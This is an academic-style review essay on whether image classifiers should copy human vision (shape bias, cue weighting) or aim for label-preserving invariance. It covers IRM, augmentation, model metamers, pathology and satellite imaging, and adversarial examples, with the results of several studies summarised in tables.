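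In all four studies where the team of clinician and machine failed to beat both members, clinicians who had been right kept their answer against a wrong machine at least 85% of the time. But they also rejected most of the correct advice that would have fixed their own mistakes. They seem to have trusted the machine too little, or to have been unable to tell good advice from bad. This does not seem to fit the researchers' description of the problem as a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it. The two largest gains came where clinicians accepted about four fifths of the correct advice.

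This supports part of the argument for predictability. A person who can tell when the machine is likely to be wrong will get more from it, and without that skill, it helps little that the machine's errors differ from the person's own. But none of the seven studies varied how human-like the machine's errors were, so they can't show that human-like errors would be easier to recognise. Five of the studies also used simulated machine advice, and the X-ray study had only 12 images.

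Theoretical work supports the same conclusion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that if people used advice perfectly, any overlap between their information and the machine's would reduce the advice's value. In that model, advice can worsen a team's performance only if the team uses it badly. People may also have some sense of what expertise they lack. According to the review *Advice from artificial intelligence*, decision-makers use machine advice more when it complements their expertise, although they do not always trust the machine more.

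A machine that advises people therefore seems better if it errs differently from them and reliably indicates when they should doubt it, for example with a well-calibrated confidence score. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, confidence scores from the person and from the network each improved the pair's accuracy, especially on the noisiest images.

All of this assumes that the person and the machine are about equally accurate. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the machine is more accurate, a person can improve by always following it, which raises the question of why the person is involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons. On some distorted images, models are already more accurate than people who see the images only briefly. Making the models' errors on those images more like people's would reduce what a human check could add, and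 doing it with the blurring method would also make the models less accurate.

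## Invariance as the alternative target

The alternative view is that developers should aim for invariance to the changes a system will meet, however the system ends up weighting cues such as shape and texture. A classifier that has to recognise cats in fog needs to give the same answer with and without the fog. It is less clear that the classifier also needs to go by shape whenever shape and texture conflict, as people do.

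Write f for the classifier, x for an image and T for a change such as adding fog. The classifier is invariant to T if, for every image x,

f(T(x)) = f(x)

On this view, a model should be invariant to a transformation T only when T preserves the label, meaning the correct answer stays the same. Turning a photograph of a cat upside down preserves its label. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9, so a program that reads digits should not be invariant to that change.

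If fog changes neither a classifier's answer nor the correct answer, the classifier is as accurate in fog as in clear weather. This follows from the definition of invariance, whereas the claim that shape bias causes robustness had to be tested, and several experiments did not support it. But invariance only preserves the accuracy a classifier already has, so a program that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly invariant but useless.

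### Ignoring texture and preferring shape

Ignoring changes of texture sounds like the same thing as preferring shape in a conflict, but a network can do either without the other.

Suppose a network scores each class by adding 3 points for a clear shape and 2 for a clear texture. It labels the elephant-skinned cat a cat, by 3 points to 2, and follows shape in every other clear conflict, so its shape bias is 1. Now suppose part of the cat is hidden and its shape earns only 1 point. The network still labels the cat correctly when it has its own fur, but when it has elephant skin, the network labels it an elephant, by 2 points to 1. Changing the texture changed the answer, so this network prefers shape but still uses texture.

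The opposite case is a network that ignores textures with no information about the class, such as brush strokes, but labels any image with elephant skin as an elephant. Repainting photographs in the style of a painting would not change its answers, yet it could score close to 0 on the cue-conflict test.

This separation has a limit. If a network correctly classifies an image of a cat, and no change of texture alters its output, it must still classify the image as a cat when elephant skin replaces the fur. Complete invariance to texture therefore gives an accurate network a high shape bias, though partial invariance need not.

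### Two cues and two kinds of damage

A simple example shows why a preference for either texture or shape can fail. Suppose images belong to one of two equally common classes, and texture and shape each indicate one class. In the training images, texture indicates the correct class 95% of the time and shape 85% of the time. Repainting the images lowers texture's accuracy to 55%, barely better than guessing, but doesn't affect shape's. Covering part of each object lowers shape's accuracy to 60% but doesn't affect texture's.

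| Rule | Training images (%) | Repainted images (%) | Partly covered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow texture | 95 | 55 | 95 |
| Follow shape | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| Toss a coin when they disagree | 90 | 70 | 77.5 |
| Follow the more reliable cue for that kind of image | 95 | 85 | 95 |

Ordinary training favours texture because texture indicates the correct label more often than shape does. Making the network follow shape instead raises accuracy by 30 points on repainted images, but lowers it by 35 points on partly covered images and 10 points on ordinary ones. Compromises do not solve the problem. The best fixed mixture follows texture in about 38% of cases where shape and texture disagree, and its accuracy is 73.5% on both repainted and partly covered images.

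No fixed preference for shape or texture withstands both kinds of damage. The rule in the last row does, but applying it requires detecting which kind of damage an image has. A network might manage part of this without special training, because covering an object weakens the evidence of its shape and the network would then rely on texture. Repainting is harder to detect because a false texture can be as clear as a real one.

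People may use something like the flexible rule, since the results of Burgert and colleagues are consistent with people using whatever evidence is left. If so, a network that copied the human preference for shape when cues conflict (0.96) would copy the wrong part of human vision.

### Which changes preserve the label

The argument that robustness doesn't require human cue weights has three premises:

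- An accurate network that is invariant to label-preserving changes is robust to them.
- Developers can identify those changes without measuring how people weight cues.
- Training can produce the invariances, including invariance to changes that the network has not met before.

The definition guarantees the first premise, but the other two need evidence.

Training images alone do not determine which changes preserve the label. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to rely on their location. Counting white pixels would also have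 worked on the training images, because the moons were smaller.

The network had taken a shortcut. The intended solution, classifying by shape, would have worked wherever the objects were. Networks also take shortcuts outside toy examples. One that detected pneumonia in X-rays did badly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

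Geirhos and colleagues write that which solution counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Classifying the stars and moons by shape was correct only because the designers intended it. If they had wanted to sort the objects by position, shape would have been the shortcut.

Invariance still depends on human judgment, which is a serious objection to any claim that it makes human vision irrelevant. People choose the labels, and when they add cropped or mirrored pictures of a cat to the training set, they decide that these still show a cat. They also build assumptions into the network. A convolutional network would have avoided the location shortcut, because it is designed to detect the same patterns everywhere in the image.

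A person who confirms that a repainted cat is still a cat supplies only the correct label, not how much weight to give fur relative to outline. A network could give the same label while weighting these cues differently from any person. Developers can therefore rely on human judgement about labels without copying how humans weight cues.

Even the reliance on human perception depends on the task. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) points out that the labels of ordinary photographs record what human annotators saw, while the label of an X-ray may come from a biopsy. Human perception does not settle whether a patient has a tumour in the way it largely settles what counts as a cat.

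### Stable features

Arjovsky and colleagues tried to find the relevant invariances in the data instead of asking people to list them. In their example, a network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network learns to classify green and beige landscapes and fails on a cow at the beach.

If the photographs come from several places, the differences between the places can reveal the problem. In one country, 80% of the cows might be on grass, and in another 90%. Each such collection is an environment. A feature is stable if its relation to the label is the same in all of them, so that

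P(Y | feature) is the same in every environment,

where Y is the label. Arjovsky and colleagues state this in terms of the average label for each value of the feature, which comes to the same thing for two classes numbered 0 and 1. The amount of grass fails the test, while the animal's own features should pass.

In the two-cue example, which cue is stable depends on the choice of environments. If each cue is equally reliable for both classes, the class that shape points to is correct 85% of the time in both the training images and the repainted ones, so only shape is stable across those two environments. Only texture is stable across the training images and the partly covered ones, and neither cue is stable across all three.

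Arjovsky and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, invariant risk minimization (IRM). It looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. The practical version minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)² ]

Here R_e(f) is the network's error in environment e, and the sum runs over the training environments. The second term penalizes the network if scaling its outputs slightly up or down would reduce its error in that environment. If it would, the network is overconfident or underconfident there, which suggests that it uses a feature whose meaning varies between environments. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

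"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method, IRM, on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, digit shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
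|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Standard, with colour removed | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRM largely ignored colour without being instructed to, but the researchers had to supply two environments that differed in how reliable colour was. A network given no colour information did better than IRM, which suggests that developers who already know the right invariance should build it in.

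### When learned invariance fails

IRM has not proved dependable. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses it with a mathematical model in which every image mixes stable features with environmental ones, such as the background. If the features combine linearly, IRM finds the best stable predictor only when there are more training environments than dimensions of environmental variation. Otherwise, its solution relies partly on environmental features. A predictor that uses only environmental features can even have a lower training error than the best stable one.

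Backgrounds can vary in thousands of ways, so this condition could require thousands of separate collections of photographs. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two environments were often enough in their experiments, but they had no proof for nonlinear networks.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a nonlinear network can nearly satisfy IRM's objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training environments without being robust elsewhere. In an environment that differs enough from those, the network makes the same predictions as a conventionally trained one on nearly all images, and its accuracy falls almost to 0 if the misleading correlation reverses. The proof does not show that training will find such a solution, and in the coloured-digit experiment it evidently did not. But a developer who saw only the training environments could hardly distinguish such a network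 from the ideal predictor.

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), co-written by three of IRM's four inventors, questions how useful such methods are in practice and proposes six small problems for testing them. Researchers continue to develop variants, including one in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025).

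### From one distortion to another

Most work on image corruption uses a simpler method, data augmentation. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes it as a dominant approach. Augmentation works well when the test images have the same kind of damage as the training images, but the invariance the model learns often doesn't carry over to other kinds of damage.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several distortions, such as blur, low contrast and noise, using images from 16 categories. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. Training on one distortion slightly improved performance on a few others and worsened it on some.

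The clearest failure involved two kinds of noise. Uniform noise makes each pixel a little lighter or darker by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either was close to chance on the other. Networks trained on eight distortions at once, including only one of the two kinds of noise, did well on all eight but got only 11% to 14% right on the noise they had not seen. Guessing would have given about 6%, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

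This counts against the premise that training can produce invariance to unfamiliar changes. It also supports one of the better arguments for human vision as a target. People had never seen many of these distortions either, yet they coped with most of them better than ordinary networks did. Human vision therefore shows that broad robustness is possible. The result does not show that cue weighting explains this robustness, although Geirhos and colleagues called shape bias a promising route to it.

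Excluding the test distortion from training does not guarantee a fair test of transfer. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that networks trained on shifted and rotated pictures did better on motion blur, although none had trained on blur. The training method overlaid several altered copies of a picture, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks like motion blur.

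To measure such resemblances, they fed altered pictures to a trained network and recorded how each alteration changed the numbers in its last hidden layer, averaged over many pictures. Let v(a) be the average change from a training alteration a, and v(c) the average change from a test corruption c. Then

distance = the smallest value of ‖v(a) − v(c)‖ among the training alterations

Taking the smallest value means one close match is enough. This fits another of their experiments, in which networks trained on a mixture of two corruptions handled the rarer one well until it was almost absent from the training images.

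Mintun and colleagues trained networks on small photographs in ten categories, using 512 combinations of nine common alterations. For 12 of the 15 test corruptions, the distance between the training alterations and the corruption had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the network's error. They also built new benchmarks from corruptions that were far from the usual ones by this measure. Training methods designed for robustness did much worse on the new corruptions than on the old, though some still beat ordinary training.

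High scores on ImageNet-C may therefore partly reflect a resemblance between its corruptions and the alterations used in training. The same worry applies, less strongly, to the large web-trained models that beat people on LAION-C. LAION-C's distortions are rare on the web, but if a few similar pictures are enough to help a model, the distortions would have to be almost absent from its training data to rule this out. Nobody can inspect every picture in such a collection, and the experiment with mixtures used much smaller networks, so it is hard to say how much of the success was transfer to unfamiliar distortions.

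A developer can respond by training on as wide a variety of image changes as possible, which does not require human cue weights. But the possible distortions are endless, and a developer cannot measure how far the training distortions are from one that nobody has thought of.

### Too much invariance

A network can also ignore changes that it should notice. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish two kinds of error by comparing a classifier D with an oracle o, a judge whose answers count as correct and who is usually a person. When an image x changes into x*, the classifier is too sensitive if

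D(x*) ≠ D(x) while o(x*) = o(x)

and too invariant if

D(x*) = D(x) while o(x*) ≠ o(x).

Tests with noise or fog detect excessive sensitivity. A network could pass all of them and still be too invariant, because every image in those tests keeps its original label.

Jacobsen and colleagues looked for excessive invariance by building a network that can run backwards. It converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information, then uses only 1,000 of them, one for each ImageNet category, to classify the image. It was about as accurate as a ResNet-18. The researchers combined the 1,000 category numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to make a new picture.

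The new picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as it gave the first. The researchers could combine almost any visible content with any set of output probabilities. They then altered images step by step until an ordinary ResNet-152 gave nearly the same outputs for them as for different images. It had the same weakness, so the reversible design was not the cause.

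They partly blame the standard training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for giving high probability to the correct label. Once a few features are enough to do that, the network gains little by using the others. To fix this, they add a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the unused numbers, and train the main network to make it fail. Under their assumptions about how the images change, this forces all the information about the label into the numbers that determine the answer.

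Training for one kind of invariance can make this problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes were more likely than undefended ones to miss changes that altered the correct label.

The proposal should therefore require a network both to keep its answer when the correct label stays the same and to change its answer when the label changes. A network that ignores texture meets the first requirement for repainted cats, but it may fail the second where texture determines the correct label.

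### Model metamers

Researchers can compare a network's invariances with people's by using metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They recorded the activity a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. Every later stage also responded in nearly the same way, and the team kept only pictures the network put in the same category as the photograph. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should have been able to name the object in the new picture.

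People mostly could not recognise the networks' metamers. The team tested ten networks trained in standard ways or on larger datasets. In each experiment, about 20 people chose among 16 categories. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs. Many of those from the last stages looked like noise, and people's accuracy on last-stage metamers was close to chance, while the networks still recognised them as easily as the photographs. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. These networks are excessively invariant by Jacobsen's definition, with people as the oracle.

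Metamers from a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained on stylized images were as hard for people to recognise as those from the ordinary versions, although stylized training moves a network's cue weighting towards the human pattern. Human-like cue weighting therefore does not produce human-like invariances. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Even with adversarial training, metamers from late stages were much harder to recognise than photographs.

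Other networks generally could not recognise a standard network's metamers either. Their recognition rates closely predicted people's, which suggests that many of the invariances are specific to one network. This is surprising because networks tend to fail on the same distorted photographs. Two networks can evidently make similar mistakes on pictures of objects and still differ in which noise patterns they classify as a cat.

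The most relevant result for choosing between invariance and human vision as a target comes from Feather and colleagues, who tested whether vision models with more recognisable metamers were also more accurate on distorted images. Across 26 models, the correlations were −0.16 for ImageNet-C and −0.17 for the 17 sets of altered images from 2021, and neither was statistically significant. Models whose invariances were closer to people's were no more robust to these distortions, as one would expect if robustness requires only the invariances relevant to the test.

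However, the comparison mixes different architectures and training methods, so it cannot rule out a causal link. Adversarially trained networks had the most recognisable metamers and are weak on some distortions, which could hide a positive relation among the other models. The benchmarks also contain no images like the metamers, so mistaking a certain pattern of noise for a cat doesn't lower a network's accuracy on ImageNet-C, and that pattern might never appear on a road.

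Recognisable metamers also would not show that a network had the invariances it needs. A program that passed its input through unchanged would do perfectly on this test, because only the original picture would match, but the program could not recognise anything.

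## Tasks in which texture is the better cue

Shape is a sensible guide to whether an image shows a cat, because the cat's outline stays the same even if its fur is replaced with elephant skin. Other labels depend on surface texture. A field has the same boundary whatever crop grows in it, and a microscope slide may show a patch of tissue with no outline. A network that copied people's tendency to recognize everyday objects by shape could discard the texture information needed for these tasks.

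### Everyday, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests with shuffled tiles, smoothed texture and missing colour on five everyday, five medical and five satellite or aerial datasets, with ResNet-50s trained on each. Because the datasets have different numbers of categories, they rescaled the results:

relative accuracy = (accuracy with the cue weakened − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

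A value of 1 means no loss, and 0 means that the network is guessing.

Shuffling did the most damage on everyday photographs. Removing colour caused a large drop on most medical datasets (chest X-rays are already grey). Smoothing the texture did moderate damage on tissue patches and blood cells but little on retinas and skin lesions. On all five satellite and aerial datasets, smoothing and removing colour both caused substantial losses, while shuffling did less damage than on everyday photographs.

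Everyday categories also differ in how much they depend on shape and texture. In ImageNet, 88% of the 1,000 categories depended more on local shape than on texture. Categories that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, guacamole, spiders' webs and stone walls, several of which are closer to materials than to objects.

The satellite result may overstate the role of texture. A smoothing filter removes small features, which in an aerial picture can include cars and roofs, so some of the loss may come from missing shapes. The task influences which cue a network uses, but so does earlier training. Networks first trained on ImageNet were affected up to 20% less by the loss of texture or colour in satellite images, and up to 7% more by shuffling.

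### Tissue on a microscope slide

Burgert and colleagues did not test changes of scanner or laboratory, which are where a texture cue is most likely to fail. Laboratories stain tissue before photographing it, and *StyPath* (2020) notes that staining quality varies within and between laboratories. A network can therefore learn the look of one hospital's slides and fail on slides from another.

In *Learning domain-agnostic visual representation for computational pathology using medically-irrelevant style transfer augmentation*, Yamashita, Long and colleagues (2021) replaced the texture, colour and contrast of the tissue in training slides with those of randomly chosen paintings, as Geirhos and colleagues had done with ImageNet. They compared this with two standard methods: stain normalization, which converts all slides to similar colours, and stain augmentation, which varies the colours during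 training.

In one task, the network had to detect breast cancer in patches of lymph node. It trained on slides from four hospitals and was tested on those from a fifth, which looked the most distinctive. Half of the patches contained tumour, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training slides | Accuracy at the fifth hospital (%) |
|---|---|
| Repainted in the style of paintings | 93.7 |
| Repainted in the style of everyday photographs | 92.3 |
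| Restyled to resemble other slides | 83.1 |
| Stain augmentation | 83.3 |
| Stain normalization | 63.1 |

The second task was to predict a genetic subtype of colorectal cancer. The score was the probability that the network ranks a random patient with the subtype above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing. When the networks were trained on slides from one institution and tested on slides from 18 others, the painting method scored 0.876, stain augmentation 0.814 and stain normalization 0.765. When the training slides came from the same 18 institutions as the test slides, the scores were 0.847, 0.816 and 0.794, and the differences were not statistically significant. Giving up the original texture and colour therefore did not measurably lower the score, even when the training and test slides came from the same institutions.

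This is good evidence that a slide's appearance can be a fragile cue, but it does not show that the network succeeded by using shape in the everyday sense. A pathologist examined maps of the regions that influenced the network's answers and recognised immune cells within the tumour and dividing cells, both known signs of the subtype. Whether a pathologist's cue counts as shape or texture depends partly on the magnification, because cells like these are part of the tissue's texture from a distance but have outlines of their own close up. The researchers had enlarged the slides before repainting them so that such detail would survive.

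Yamashita and colleagues also did not separate the effect of shape from the effect of variety. Stylizing with paintings worked better than stylizing with other slides, and they suggest this may be because paintings have a wider range of colours and textures. Their results fit Mummadi and colleagues' view that stylization helps by varying the training images.

### Land cover from above

Satellite and aerial images change with the sensor, the region and the season. A wheat field is green in spring and stubble in autumn, so a network that relies on texture and colour could fail within a year. The field's outline stays the same after the harvest, but a network that relied on it couldn't identify the wheat.

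*Label-Decoupled Style Augmentation for Domain Generalization in Multi-Label Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (Almouradi and Aptoula, 2026) tested how well a ResNet-50 transfers between three collections of aerial images that differ in sensor, region and resolution. The network was trained on two collections and tested on the third. It had to identify which of six things each image contained: buildings, cars, trees, water, pavement or ships. The score was mean average precision, which is 100% when, for every label, the network ranks every image that contains the thing above every image that does not.

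Ordinary training averaged 66.5% on the unfamiliar collection, compared with 95.4% for networks trained and tested on the same collection. Three existing methods that randomise style inside the network raised the average to between 69.0% and 70.2%. They change the typical strength and spread of each internal signal, which carry much of an image's style, without changing the layout.

Such methods treat the whole picture as having one style, so the look of dark water can end up on a ship. Almouradi and Aptoula restricted the changes to each labeled region and mostly swapped styles between images that share that label, so that water from one sensor takes on the look of water from another. Their best version reached 71.5%, a small lead of 1.3 points over the best existing method, and they adjusted some settings by hand.

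The refined method teaches the network which variations in the surface of water leave the label unchanged, rather than teaching it to ignore the surface. This is closer to the invariance proposal than to the shape proposal. Almouradi and Aptoula did not measure shape bias, so the gain can't count as evidence for shape bias.

Shape also failed to transfer. On the hardest collection, taken over Zeebrugge at 5 centimetres per pixel, a network with ordinary training scored 42% for cars and 43% for buildings, compared with about 98% for a network trained on that collection. Cars and buildings have distinctive outlines, but a change of resolution alters their visible shape as well as their texture. After the images are resized for the network, a car 4.5 metres long is about 34 pixels long in the Zeebrugge images, 13 in the second collection and at most 3 in the third.

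*CoDEx* (2025) trains a specialist network on satellite images from each region, partly because methods that seek a single invariant model often fail to beat simple baselines. It calls the problem of distribution shifts in Earth observation "mostly unsolved".

### Species, breeds and materials

Closely related animals have similar outlines, so other cues have to distinguish them. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, measured how well objects can be recognised from each cue alone. They converted photographs into three kinds of picture: a depth map of the object for shape, four grey patches of its surface for texture, and a scrambled image that kept only its colours. They trained a separate ResNet-18 on each kind, and 109 people classified the same kinds of picture.

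The test used three groups of ImageNet categories, which the researchers had picked because shape, texture or colour seemed to define them.

| Categories defined by | Observer | Shape only (%) | Texture only (%) | Colour only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Networks | 90 | 84 | 71 |
| Shape | People | 90 | 49 | 17 |
| Texture | Networks | 64 | 81 | 65 |
| Texture | People | 33 | 40 | 11 |
| Colour | Networks | 70 | 73 | 82 |
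| Colour | People | 32 | 20 | 47 |

Because the researchers chose the categories by intuition, it is no surprise that the expected cue usually won. The human results are still informative. With no special training, people recognised the texture-defined categories somewhat better from texture than from shape. Their strong preference for shape on cats and bicycles does not mean that shape is always their best cue. (The networks' higher scores owe something to practice, since they had about 800 training images per category and people saw two examples.)

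Ge and colleagues then combined the three networks and estimated how much each contributed to the final answer. For bird species, colour contributed most, which they attribute to the birds' similar shapes and feathers. So texture isn't always the best substitute for shape. This fits the small gain on new bird species that Shi and colleagues got by suppressing texture.

Dog breeds are a second case. Lucieri, Schmeisser and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Shape-Bias of Deep Learning for Dermoscopic Skin Lesion Classification*, split images into waves of light and dark. The position of the waves (phase) mostly determines the edges, and their strength (amplitude) carries much of the colour and contrast. On everyday categories, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with phase alone and to 50% with amplitude alone. On dog breeds, it fell from 93% to 82% with phase alone and to 27% with amplitude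 alone. Edges still carried most of the information about breed, but removing amplitude lowered accuracy by about twice as much as it did for everyday categories. With phase alone, the networks most often confused beagles with English foxhounds, which have a similar build.

Neither study tested these cues under a change of lighting or season, but one of Ge's results shows how an informative cue can also be fragile. In a dataset of vehicles, colour was a good guide to military ones because they were always green, but that rule would fail on a sand-coloured tank.

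### Dermatologists and other trained observers

Lucieri and colleagues focused mainly on skin lesions, which doctors photograph through a magnifier to look for cancer. When they trained networks on one cue at a time, colour worked best. Texture came second in one collection of images and shape in another, so the ranking of cues can vary even within a single medical task.

They then tried a training method meant to improve robustness by favouring shape. It combines the phase of one image with the amplitude of a second and keeps the first image's label. They compared it with their own reverse version, which keeps the second image's label.

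| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | Favouring phase (%) | Favouring amplitude (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole or melanoma, small collection | 82.0 | 80.4 | 82.4 |
| Mole or melanoma, large collection | 88.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Several diagnoses, small collection | 69.1 | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| Several diagnoses, large collection | 85.9 | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| Everyday categories | 97.8 | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| Dog breeds | 92.5 | 91.5 | 91.9 |

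Favouring phase lowered accuracy on three of the four skin tasks, by up to about three points. Lucieri and colleagues conclude that shape bias does not suit this field. Their results support a weaker claim, because the method also lowered accuracy by about a point on everyday categories and dog breeds, and Hermann and colleagues found a similar trade-off on ImageNet. More importantly, the method is meant to help when images change, as they did between hospitals in the pathology study. This experiment could not test for that benefit because all the test images came from the same collections as the training images.

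The comparison with human vision is harder here because most people can't diagnose a melanoma, so the comparison has to be with dermatologists. Yamashita and colleagues assumed, without testing this, that medical experts prefer shape just as other people do. The diagnostic methods that Lucieri and colleagues describe suggest otherwise. Dermatologists look for features of texture and colour, such as a "pigment network" (a mesh of brown lines) or a blue-white veil. Under one common rule, they score a lesion's asymmetry and border along with its colours and inner structures. Experienced doctors also seem to recognise many lesions by their overall pattern, without working through a list.

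Descriptions of a method are weaker evidence than measurements of what experts do when cues conflict. Expertise also may not remove the preference for shape. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports an experiment by Malhotra and colleagues in which people learned new categories that texture predicted better than shape. They still relied on shape, while the networks did not. If some of that habit survives years of practice, experts may be less accurate than the image allows, and a network that weighted cues the same way would make the same errors.

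### Which human to copy

"Human-like" can therefore mean several different targets. Untrained people follow shape when cues conflict on everyday objects, but they do better with texture when texture defines the categories. Dermatologists learn to look for colours and surface patterns that others would not notice. A developer who wants to match human cue weighting has to choose which people and which task to match. The figure of 0.96 applies only to untrained viewers and 16 everyday categories.

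A defender of human vision could accept this and propose copying the experts in each field. That is more sensible than training every network towards 0.96, but it gives up the idea's original appeal, that copying one well-measured human trait would make machines robust in general. It also fails where there is no human standard to copy, as with the genetic subtype of a colorectal tumour.

Choosing the most informative cue instead of the human one would not make a network robust either. Texture and colour help identify tissue, yet networks trained on slides with the original texture and colour replaced did much better at a new hospital. The right choice depends on what will change between training and use, as in the example with two cues and two kinds of damage. A pathology developer can find that out by testing slides from another laboratory, but not by measuring how people recognise cats.

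## Adversarial attack, where human perception sets the standard

Human judgement is part of the definition of adversarial attacks on everyday photographs. If someone slightly alters a photograph of a cat and a network labels it a truck, this counts as a mistake only because people still see a cat. These attacks allow no independent check like the genetic test a pathology laboratory can use to verify a classifier's answer, whatever anyone sees in the slide. This makes them the hardest case for anyone who wants to design robust machines without reference to human vision.

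*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as one that causes a mistake, even if the answer matches human judgement. For example, arithmetic can establish whether a number is prime, whatever people guess. Object recognition has no equivalent test, so Elsayed and colleagues used the label that people had given the original photograph and assumed that a small change would not alter the true class.

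Most research limits how much an attacker may change an image, as a proxy for whether people would still see the same thing in it. Each pixel has brightness values from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most a fixed amount, ε. With ε = 8/255, no value moves by more than 8 steps. A network's robust accuracy is the share of images that it still classifies correctly under attack within that limit.

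### Useful patterns that people do not notice

A network that falls for such small changes seems to be malfunctioning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that it is often using patterns that really do predict the label. Suppose there are two classes, numbered y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f turns an image x into a number. The feature is useful if, for some ρ above 0,

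average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ

It is also robust if it still points the right way after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change δ for each image, so that for some γ above 0,

average of [lowest value of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. It helps with ordinary photographs, but a change that people hardly notice can reverse it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes robust features as including distinguishable edges and meaningful colour combinations, and non-robust features as looking like noise to people.

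To find out how much information the non-robust features carry, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on photographs whose labels would look wrong to a person. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and a restricted version of ImageNet. They altered a photograph of a dog, for example, just enough for an ordinary network to classify it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

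| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photographs, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs, same wrong label for the whole class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because every dog in it had the same wrong label. A network that learned from what people can see would have called ordinary dogs cats and scored close to zero. The actual network must have learned mostly from the alterations, so they contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

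The team also ran the reverse experiment. They made training images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust network. The same training on unmodified photographs gives almost no robustness, so the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data.

This does not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have constructed some that exploit no useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one trained network.

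Still, the result is the best argument for making human-like vision the target. During training, a noise-like pattern that predicts "cat" is as useful to a network as a pair of ears, and a network that discards it may lose accuracy on ordinary photographs. The pattern is a weakness only because people have decided which changes to an image should not matter. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples "a fundamentally human phenomenon". They conclude that networks will become both robust and interpretable only if developers build human priors (assumptions about which features to use) into training.

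### A fixed distance in place of human judgement

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that even small changes to an image can alter what people see in it. The usual prior is that small changes should not matter, so a network that follows it and ignores every change within a set limit can fail to meet the human standard.

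One of their examples is a photograph of a goldfinch. They replaced the bird with a pineapple in one copy and added faint random noise to another, so that both copies were equally far from the original when measured over all the pixels. People see a new object in the first copy and no difference in the second. A network that ignores every change of that size will miss the pineapple.

A better measure of distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original classification task. Such a measure would always place two images of the same class closer together than two images of different classes. Anyone who had it could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled one.

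They tested this on MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, because it was the only dataset on which networks had become strongly robust. They tried to turn digits into different ones by changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.4 of the full range, then showed the results to 40 people. At least 70% of viewers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the images a program altered and 88% of those one of the researchers altered by hand.

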